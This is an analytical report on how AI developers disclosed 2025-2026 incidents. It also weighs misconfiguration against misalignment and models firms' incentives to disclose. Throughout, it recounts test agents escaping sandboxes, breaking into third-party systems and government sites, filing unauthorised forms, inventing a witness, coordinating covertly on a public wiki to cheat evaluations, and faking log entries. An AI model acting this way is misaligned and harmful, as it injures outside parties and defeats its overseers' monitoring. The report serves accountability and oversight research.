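The visa case took far longer to come to light. An Anthropic test model submitted 19 visa applications through a live US State Department website in August 2025 and another in May 2026, a department official told PJ Media (*AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers*, 2026). Anthropic contacted officials on 8 October, more than 13 months after the first batch. The department did not process any of the 20 applications because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit (*Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*).

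The State Department supplied these numbers, because Anthropic's report named no affected agency. Anthropic said it left out names because it did not want to expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because they had asked it not to name them. Both reasons are reasonable for the university whose server Claude exploited, but weaker for a public form that anybody can submit, and a count of the applications would have exposed nothing. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted government forms by mistake, but not that 20 of them were visa applications.

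Anthropic told people in a sensible order. It informed the Philadelphia police on Wednesday and the State Department on Thursday. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that it contacted the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI safety, on Friday. In the two cases with known dates, Anthropic told the affected party before it told the White House unit or the public.

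### Meta and the contractor it shared with Anthropic

Meta disclosed its case in a reply to the press. On 6 August *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that one of Meta's models had exploited a security flaw during a test after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Meta confirmed this to Fortune. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Meta was still investigating and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

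The day before, Meta had launched Muse Code, a coding agent that competes with products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was already investigating the incident when it answered Fortune, so it may well have known about it when it launched the product. The article contains no evidence that the launch affected the timing of the disclosure. But customers deciding whether to give Muse Code access to their systems would have wanted to know that another Meta agent had misused access during a test.

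Meta confirmed the event but did not say when it happened, when it was discovered or who was affected. The comparison with other companies also revealed little, because "similar" behaviour could have meant getting out through a previously unknown software flaw, as OpenAI's agents had, or using a connection that somebody had left open, as Claude had.

Meta's case and Anthropic's involved the same contractor, Irregular, which builds cybersecurity evaluations and helps developers run them. Irregular made the test environments in all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Developers hire such contractors to get more varied tests than they could build alone and an outside opinion of their models, but one faulty set-up can affect several customers. Because all five incidents at the two rival firms involved Irregular, they are not independent evidence of how often agents misbehave.

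Anthropic's July report describes Irregular's mistake in two ways. It attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding between the companies in one place and to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about in another. The first explanation suggests that the two firms had different ideas of how the environment should work, and the second that they agreed but someone got a setting wrong. Anthropic did not say which was closer to the truth, though it admitted that both firms could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly. It also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

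Irregular knew of the problem by 27 July, when Anthropic notified it. Three days later, Anthropic published a report urging other developers to review their tests. Either Irregular or the report could have led Meta to its own case, but it is not established whether Irregular warned Meta or Meta found the incident itself.

In August, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check that each challenge has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asked them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. All four prompts in Anthropic's break-ins had contained a false statement like this.

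Not every case involved Irregular, however. The attack on Hugging Face began on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and AISI ran the UK test itself.

### When did Google know?

In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google also confirmed a breach that one of its agents had committed in May.

It is unclear when Google first learned of the breach, but it was no earlier than May and no later than when Google confirmed it. If its staff recognised the breach when it happened, the publication lag was about four months, longer than any known lag at OpenAI or Anthropic. If they found it only by searching old records after OpenAI's July disclosure, the publication lag could be a few weeks, and most of the four months would be due to poor monitoring.

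### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

A developer whose agent has broken into a third party's system can blame the test or the model, and Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. "Misconfiguration" means people set up the test badly, which they can usually fix quickly. "Misalignment" means the model behaved in a way its developer did not intend, which matters more to customers because they may be using the same model.

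Its July report ended with a list of four differences from OpenAI's case:

- Anthropic had found its incidents by reviewing its own transcripts, before the affected organisations noticed anything.
- Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw to escape.
- The incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".
- Anthropic's newest model had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real.

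The open connection is a real difference, and Anthropic has not had to correct that claim. The claim about discovery is also accurate, though Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review. The victims' failure to notice the break-ins does not reflect well on Anthropic, which also missed them for months.

For the September assessment, Anthropic replayed the newest model's run from the point where the model had recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays, and Anthropic concluded that its good behaviour in the original run may have been lucky.

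Anthropic also withdrew the "operational failure" label. On 31 August it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September it was calling the alignment problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

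The best evidence for the misalignment label comes from the Mythos 5 run that produced the malicious package, in which the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same system outputs one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly reached that conclusion only three times, about 1% of the total. So it could recognise the evidence but mostly failed to while it had a task to finish.

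Anthropic then replayed the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Just before the model committed to its plan, this evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as before. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. If an honest mistake about the simulation had been the main cause, the model's behavior should have changed along with what it said about its surroundings.

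Good evidence also supports the misconfiguration label. None of the break-ins would have happened in a properly sealed environment, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7's confusion was partly understandable because the real company shared a name with the fictional one, and the model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had no approved way to give up when its target disappeared. When Anthropic offered one in replays, the model always abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that the target was down.

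Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A clearer prompt would probably have helped, but one sentence at the start might not have kept the model within those limits for a whole run. The runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

In the UK case, AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, so the behaviour did not depend on a connection left open by accident. AISI found faults in its own test. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. But the agent also went outside the test in some runs where it had everything it needed.

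Anthropic later replayed the transcript from one point with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays, against 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. A faulty test can't explain that gap, since all the models faced the same test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models.

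One limitation of these experiments is that they took place in simulations, so a model that said its surroundings were simulated was correct. In Anthropic's September replication, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models roughly 30%, but the newer models always said first that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested.

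The evidence supports using both labels for the break-ins. An open connection explains how Claude could reach strangers' systems, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking them when other models mostly did not. The October form cases look different. Haiku's instructions for the example tasks barred it from logging in or entering personal data but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. That is mostly a failure of instructions, although a more careful model would not have invented a witness. In another test, Haiku was supposed to stop before the final submission but submitted the form because it expected one more confirmation page. This looks like an ordinary mistake that neither label describes well.

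The table dates publication from each developer's own first statement, except where it names AISI.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to affected party | Publication | Who spoke first | Stated cause | Transcripts released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face | Models escaped a test through an unknown software flaw | Fragments |
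| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, Australian time | Australia's prime minister | Unintended actions while looking up answers | None known |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Operational failure; from August, alignment problems too | One |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic | Misconfigured test; alignment review unfinished in September | None known |
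| Anthropic: Mythos 5 in the UK test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July, by AISI | GitHub by 4 August, from AISI | AISI 4 August; Anthropic's assessment 23 October | AISI | Persistent agent, hard task, open internet and weak monitoring (AISI) | Not established |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police | Claude was producing example content; instructions allowed forms | Quoted lines |
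| Anthropic: visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October, agency unnamed | Anthropic on forms in general; State Department on the numbers | Not established for this case | None known |
| Meta: test run by Irregular | Not established | By 6 August 2026 | Not established | 6 August | *The Information* | "Similar" to other companies' cases | None with the confirmation |
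| Google: May breach | May 2026 | Not established | Not established | September | Google, after the Wall Street Journal's inquiry | Not established | None known |

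## How much do the reports leave out, and who finds what firms miss?

Meta confirmed its incident without giving a date or naming a victim, and such gaps are common. Manifold Security, a start-up that sells software for monitoring AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent did something harmful that its operator had not intended. On 30 October 2026 the ledger had 59 entries, covering incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them and the exact model and version in 12%, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Manifold also found that 92% of what it calls the core details of an agent's set-up were missing or incomplete. These details include the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the reasoning settings.

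Manifold has a commercial interest in these results. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) describes one of its products, which maps the outside tools and software that a customer's agents depend on, and customers have more reason to buy it if they believe developers tell them little. The 12% figure is still easy to check, because a report either states the version or doesn't. The 24% figure depends more on Manifold's judgement of what counts as full disclosure. For example, Anthropic's July report described Irregular's mistake in two ways that don't quite agree, so two fair-minded readers could score it differently.

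The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The interval ranged from 10 days for the Hugging Face attack to more than 13 months for Anthropic's first visa applications. It includes both the time taken to discover an incident and the time taken to disclose it, so a firm with poor monitoring can have the same interval as one that knew about an incident and delayed reporting it. The true median is probably longer, because the ledger includes only incidents that have been reported. An incident that began in September 2026 could appear only if it was disclosed in less than two months. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the software company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he thought the right interval depended on the kind of incident and how long repairs take.

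### Why published incidents are a poor measure of conduct

METR, which helped review the Hugging Face attack, publishes a list of incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. By June 2026 the list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries. METR found 18 of them while testing models that developers had shared with it, and companies supplied two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's system cards provided 21 of these, including 13 from the material on Mythos Preview alone, and an OpenAI blog post provided three. None of the 24 came from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI publications.

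The public cases include seven times as many from Anthropic's models as from OpenAI's, and none from Google's. Anthropic publishing more descriptions that METR could use is a better explanation than its models misbehaving more often. METR had an AI agent search public documents and kept the incidents that were described in enough detail, so it would probably have left out an incident that a developer described in one vague sentence. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

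This is reporting bias: the incidents that reach a list are not a fair sample of those that happen. The number a firm publishes is roughly a product of five things:

published incidents = runs × failure rate × share of runs reviewed × share of failures that reviewers recognise × share of those that the firm publishes

Only the second term measures how the agents behave. Suppose two firms each run their agents a million times a year, and the agents commit one authorisation failure in every 10,000 runs. Both firms review a random sample of their logs, recognise every failure in that sample, and publish 80% of the failures they find. Firm A reviews 60% of its logs and Firm B reviews 5%.

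| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm B with five times the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Runs reviewed | 600,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures found | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| Incidents published | 48 | 4 | 20 |

Firm A publishes twelve times as many incidents as Firm B, which makes it look worse although their agents behave identically. If Firm B's agents failed five times as often as Firm A's, Firm B would still publish fewer than half as many incidents.

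A review that finds no failures doesn't show that there were none. If a random sample of n runs contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. If Firm B's review of 50,000 runs found no failures, there could still be up to about 60 in the full million. A reader can do this calculation only if the firm says how many runs it reviewed and how it chose them.

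Real reviews are targeted rather than random. Anthropic's July search focused on cybersecurity tests, where break-ins were most likely, but still missed the January case. Its published total later rose from three break-in incidents to four because it had searched more, not because its agents had got worse.

Comparing the growth in reported incidents with the growth in public attention gives a partial check on reporting bias. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The review found 698 incidents related to scheming, in which a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people it works for. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. Adjusting for the growth in discussion leaves a nearly threefold rise (4.9 ÷ 1.7). Wider use of agents might explain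 some or all of that rise, because the figures are counts of incidents, not rates per run.

Developers' internal totals are far larger than any public list. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said that the incidents ranged from bypassing safeguards to escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites, and that many had not become public.

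That total includes failed attempts and some tests in which the company tried to make the model misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. A small failure rate can also produce a large count. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial test that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce about 10,500 attempts. Ordinary work should produce fewer, since most tasks don't require an escape.

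| Count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | Unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026 | About 30 |
| METR | Deliberate acts against users' intentions, leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour | 44 |
| Manifold, via IT Brew | Publicly reported harmful actions that the operator did not intend | 59 |
| OraCore | Scheming-related incidents in public transcripts | 698 |
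| Mills | Problematic steps under investigation, including failed attempts and some deliberate provocation | Tens of thousands |

These totals are consistent with one another because the internal investigations include events that METR deliberately leaves out. Subtracting the public totals from Mills's figure therefore would not show how many serious incidents developers have concealed.

### Ratings of policies and documents

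Ratings avoid the counting problem because they are based on what each firm has committed to or published. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared developers' arrangements for reporting incidents in late 2025. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

The same assessment found larger differences in what the firms published about people who misuse their models. OpenAI had published eight such reports since February 2024, Anthropic had published two in 2025, and Google had one relevant publication. Meta reported regularly on abuse of its social platforms but not of its frontier models, and the institute listed no such reports from xAI. These reports are weak evidence of how open a firm would be about its own failures, because describing other people's misuse that it caught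 is much less damaging to a firm than describing its own agent breaking into another company.

The ratings did not predict the firms' behaviour in 2026 very well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had a blank entry for a reporting framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI later published long incident reports, while Meta answered a journalist's question and promised a retrospective.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 leading agent products, using public information and emails with their developers. Only four of the 30 had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A system card for the model alone may not show a customer what the product can access. The index is a limited guide to the events of 2026 because it covers products, while most of the intrusions that OpenAI and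 Anthropic disclosed came from their own training and evaluation runs.

### What people outside the firms found

Several outsiders made an incident public before the developer did, but only Hugging Face and AISI are known to have detected the agents' activity themselves. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police had learned of it from the developers.

Outsiders played a larger part in the wiki case. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly inactive German programming wiki, to trade tips on cheating in their evaluations. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators had already begun deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded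 by posting a workaround on a backup page.

OpenAI probably knew as well. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after the wiki received visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses, and the researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits what OpenAI employees told Reuters about having known for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The moderators saw that something was wrong months before the public did, but they could not connect it to a pattern at a large AI company.

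After the first story, other people knew what to look for. On the day it broke, the programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, wrote that there were already hints of many more affected wikis. A German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the collective's data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents used. Six days after the first story, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that his group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Fortune (2026) also reported that the list grew as more researchers searched, so its length partly reflects how many people were looking. Most finds consisted of a few posts. Many had not been independently confirmed, and volunteers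 had not traced most of the sites to any company.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that publishes AI-generated summaries of incidents, and this monitor handled the same case badly. The wiki activity took place in 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the case with the Hugging Face attack. Anyone counting entries would count the wiki case three times. The AI Incident Database avoids this problem by grouping press reports under numbered incidents, with 12 reports under its entry for Hugging Face.

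Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, searched more systematically. It examined thousands of requests that had gone through urlquery, a web security service with public records, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. It found agent activity from as early as 6 March 2026, more than two months before the first note on OpenAI's package server. It also found failed attempts to get around security on a University of New Mexico digital library and a public data service. This method can only detect agents that used urlquery. An agent that connected to a website directly would appear in that site's own logs, which Transluce cannot see.

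Accounts differ on how much OpenAI learned from Transluce. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* credits Transluce with bringing all the US government cases to light and says they reportedly happened without OpenAI's knowledge. The Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) gives Transluce less credit. OpenAI said it had discovered the activity during its own review. Transluce said it had given OpenAI new details about activity that was already partly known, and it separately reported a failed attack on an Education Department website. The Associated Press account is more convincing because it draws on statements from both organisations, though Transluce's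 investigation may still have affected when OpenAI disclosed the activity.

Establishing whose agent visited a site is often harder than establishing that an agent did. Transluce found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, and reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. The tactics resembled those of agents Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but it did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to the company, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

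Even a large organisation with its own security staff had this difficulty. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, described its investigation in *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found unauthorised edits, almost all in test areas, failed attempts to compromise a public note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests for data. It found no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate. Throughout, it wrote that it "believed" the agents were OpenAI's.

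The Wikimedia Foundation wrote only that the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI's AI agents across its platforms* left out the "may". Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reported that OpenAI had not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage. The foundation and OpenAI would need to compare their logs to settle the question. The foundation asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify, which would let a site attribute at least some visits without a developer's help.

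Reviewers who work inside a company can see much more, but the company controls their access. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood examine the Hugging Face attack for a few days at its offices. It limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of its own infrastructure, according to Nolan. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups must weigh how hard to press a company against the risk of losing access. That concern is reasonable, although these reviewers did publish findings that contradicted OpenAI's first account of its agents' motives. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent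 root-cause investigations*.

Internal logs may also become less reliable. In its June list, METR reported that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. After finding successfully faked entries in the Hugging Face transcripts, METR warned on 6 October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It recommended protecting the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure.

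### Developers that have published little

Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers are missing from most of the public record. TechRadar's count includes none of them. Microsoft is also missing from the Future of Life Institute's comparison and from the public cases in METR's list, so readers can't judge its agents from either source.

The Future of Life Institute found that xAI aimed for "public transparency" about its risk policies but had not said whether it would publish reports on misuse or misalignment. It found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other firms. On 14 October 2026, a volunteer post listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported that xAI's Grok 4.5 and models from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had tried to get around website restrictions during runs of public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can use.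 The attempts involved bot checks and registration at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The post did not establish that any of them succeeded.

Even this is weak evidence of how candid the developers are. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark, so xAI, MiniMax and Z.ai may not have run these tests or seen the logs. Z.ai also lets people download its GLM models and run them on their own machines, where the person running a model may be the only one with a record of its misbehaviour.

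Chinese firms may also report to the state without telling the public. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute cites Chinese rules that require providers to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities. These rules mainly concern what a model generates and how people use it, so they may not cover a break-in by an agent. Z.ai told the institute that it had a written emergency plan and a round-the-clock duty roster, and had held at least one live drill in the previous year. That is more than most firms have described, but it is the company's own account of its preparations and includes no public information about what has gone wrong.

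A developer's silence could mean that its agents have behaved well, that nobody has checked, that the firm found something and kept quiet, or that it told only a regulator or a victim. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* argues that the AI industry has neglected observability, the ability to see what its systems are doing, which makes a failure to check quite plausible. Outside searches also cover developers unevenly. Wikimedia focused on OpenAI's agents, and the volunteers started from traces those agents had left, so both were less likely to find other developers' agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were silent until the summer. On 1 July 2026, the public did not know about Claude's break-ins in January and April, or about the OpenAI agent that had entered the Medicare portal in June.

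## What does a firm gain or lose by reporting a failure in detail?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that a firm gains little by keeping quiet, an argument known as unravelling. To apply it to AI, suppose each developer has a safety quality v between 0 and 1, which measures how good its agents and controls would look to someone who had read all its logs. Every value is equally likely, so outsiders who know nothing about a developer estimate its v at 0.5. The developer knows its own v and can either publish it or say nothing.

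Suppose only developers above 0.8 publish at first. The silent ones range from 0 to 0.8, so outsiders estimate a silent developer at 0.4. That estimate is too low for a developer at 0.7, so it publishes, as does everyone else above 0.4. The remaining silent developers average 0.2, which gives those between 0.2 and 0.4 a reason to publish, and so on. In the end, only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith makes the same argument about students who choose whether to reveal their grades.

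If this were true of AI agents, customers could treat Microsoft's or xAI's silence as a confession. But the argument needs some strong assumptions:

- The firm has the information, and outsiders know that it does.
- Publishing costs the firm nothing.
- The firm can stay silent but cannot lie, perhaps because an auditor or a court would catch it.
- Outsiders notice the silence and draw the right conclusion.
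- The firm cares only about what outsiders think of it now.

Incident reports meet these conditions poorly. A developer can publish a report that leaves things out, and outsiders often don't know what is missing. When Anthropic left the deleted records out of its July report, no reader could have noticed the omission and thought worse of the company for it. Unravelling should therefore be better at revealing whether a firm has had an incident than at revealing the details.

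A report of a failure is also bad news, unlike most grades. It helps a firm only if outsiders would otherwise imagine something worse. Before July 2026 few people suspected that Claude had broken into anyone's systems, so Anthropic would have gained little by telling them it had.

### If speaking has a cost

Verrecchia (1983) kept the rest of the argument but dropped free publication. Let publishing cost c, measured on the same scale as v, so that a developer that publishes ends up with v − c. Let t be the quality at which a developer doesn't mind either way. Everyone below t stays silent, and silent developers average t/2, so

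t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. A developer at 0.4 that publishes ends up with 0.2, the same value outsiders would have assumed if it had kept quiet. A developer at 0.3 would end up with 0.1, so it keeps quiet. A cost equal to a fifth of the scale therefore keeps two-fifths of developers from publishing, and at c = 0.5 nobody publishes. Outsiders still rightly read silence as bad news, but they can no longer tell a mediocre silent developer from a terrible one.

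Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that the cost should depend on how bad the news is. For AI incidents it surely does, since a worse intrusion is likely to bring a larger lawsuit. Allowing for this changes the result only modestly. If the cost falls steadily from 0.4 for the worst developer to zero for the best, it still averages 0.2 across all developers, and the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

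In the model, outsiders' valuations average 0.5 whether or not anyone publishes, so developers as a group gain nothing from publishing and lose the money they spend on it. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, although society might still want it to disclose. OpenAI's statement of 21 July, for example, led Anthropic to find break-ins that three organisations could then start to clean up, and OpenAI got nothing for that.

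### If outsiders cannot tell whether a firm knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost them nothing to release. His answer was that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. Say that they think a developer has it with probability p. (Smith's slides use p for the opposite, the chance that it has none.)

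A silent developer may know nothing, which has probability 1 − p, or it may know its v and be hiding it, which has probability p × t. Developers that know nothing average 0.5, and those that are hiding something average t/2. Outsiders therefore put a silent developer at

[(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p t]

A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so this value must equal t. Multiplying out gives

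p t² + 2(1 − p) t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

The share of developers that stay silent is √(1 − p), and the share of silent developers that are hiding something is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer has the information (p) | Threshold (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
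| 0.7 | 0.35 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |

When p is 0.5, a silent developer is probably uninformed, so one with bad news can stay silent and be taken for uninformed too. When p is 0.9, most silent developers are withholding bad news. Silence is then more damaging, so more developers disclose what they know.

Smith suggests choosing between the two models by whether outsiders can tell that managers have the information. If managers plainly have it, a cost of disclosure is the likelier reason for withholding it. Dye's model suits cases in which outsiders can't tell. Agent failures include both kinds of case. A developer nearly always knows which model version it was running, yet Manifold found the exact version in only 12% of its entries. Ignorance can't explain many of those gaps, so either the developers saw a cost in naming the version or too few readers cared about it. Outsiders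 have far more trouble telling whether a developer has discovered a particular intrusion. Anthropic told investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Even rivals have trouble judging. Altman questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understand each other's safety practices, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

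### Did OpenAI's statement make silence suspicious?

Dye's model may explain why four developers acknowledged intrusions between July and September 2026. Before OpenAI's statement on 21 July, few outsiders would have expected a developer to have searched its old evaluation logs for break-ins. Afterwards such a search was an obvious step, and on 30 July Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to search theirs. If p, the probability outsiders assign to a developer having searched, rose from 0.5 to 0.9, developers with a quality between 0.24 and 0.41 would have switched from silence to disclosure.

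Similar runs of disclosures have happened in other industries. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to poor countries. Waste-management firms likewise followed when Chambers Development wrote off some of its costs. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* uses a related model to show that the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information.

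A falling disclosure cost would also produce this run of announcements. The first developer to admit a break-in faces the headlines alone, whereas Meta could describe its case as similar to those at other companies. Cutting the cost c from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the disclosure threshold in Verrecchia's model from 0.4 to 0.2, roughly the same effect as the rise in p has in Dye's. The timing of the announcements isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. That would require knowing whether each firm already knew about its incident when its rivals disclosed theirs.

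Anthropic says it found its incidents only when it began searching after OpenAI's statement. The statement therefore prompted a search, and cannot have persuaded Anthropic to report incidents it was already hiding. This still broadly fits Dye's model, because a firm has more reason to search when outsiders assume it has already searched.

A warning from the contractor Irregular could instead explain Meta's disclosure. If Irregular warned Meta after hearing from Anthropic, both companies' incidents came from the same faulty set-up, and Meta might have found its own even if no rival had published anything. Irregular can't explain OpenAI's case, and nothing connects it to Google's.

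Press inquiries explain Meta's and Google's timing better than a general rise in suspicion does. Only a week passed between Anthropic's report and the story in *The Information*, too little time to tell whether Meta would have spoken unprompted. Google confirmed its breach well over a month after OpenAI's statement, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked. A reporter's specific question raises p for one firm almost to 1, because readers will take a refusal to comment as a sign that it has something to hide.

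Guttman and Kremer (2024) studied voluntary disclosure when outside news, which may be true or false, can also reveal the information. In their model, a manager always discloses good enough values and never discloses bad enough ones. For values in between, the manager sometimes discloses and sometimes doesn't, and neither choice is a mistake. Two developers with equally bad incidents could therefore behave differently without one being more honest, so a single case is weak evidence of a company's character.

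The chance of exposure can be added to Verrecchia's model. Suppose that someone else reveals a silent developer's v with probability q, and that the developer then loses k for having kept quiet. At the threshold,

t − c = q(t − k) + (1 − q) t/2, so t = 2(c − qk) ÷ (1 − q)

If c stays at 0.2 and q is 0.5, a loss of 0.3 from getting caught lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, and more developers disclose. If the loss is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.6. The risk of exposure encourages disclosure only if getting caught would hurt a developer more than speaking would have. A company that expects a brief confirmation to satisfy the press therefore has good reason to stay silent until a reporter calls.

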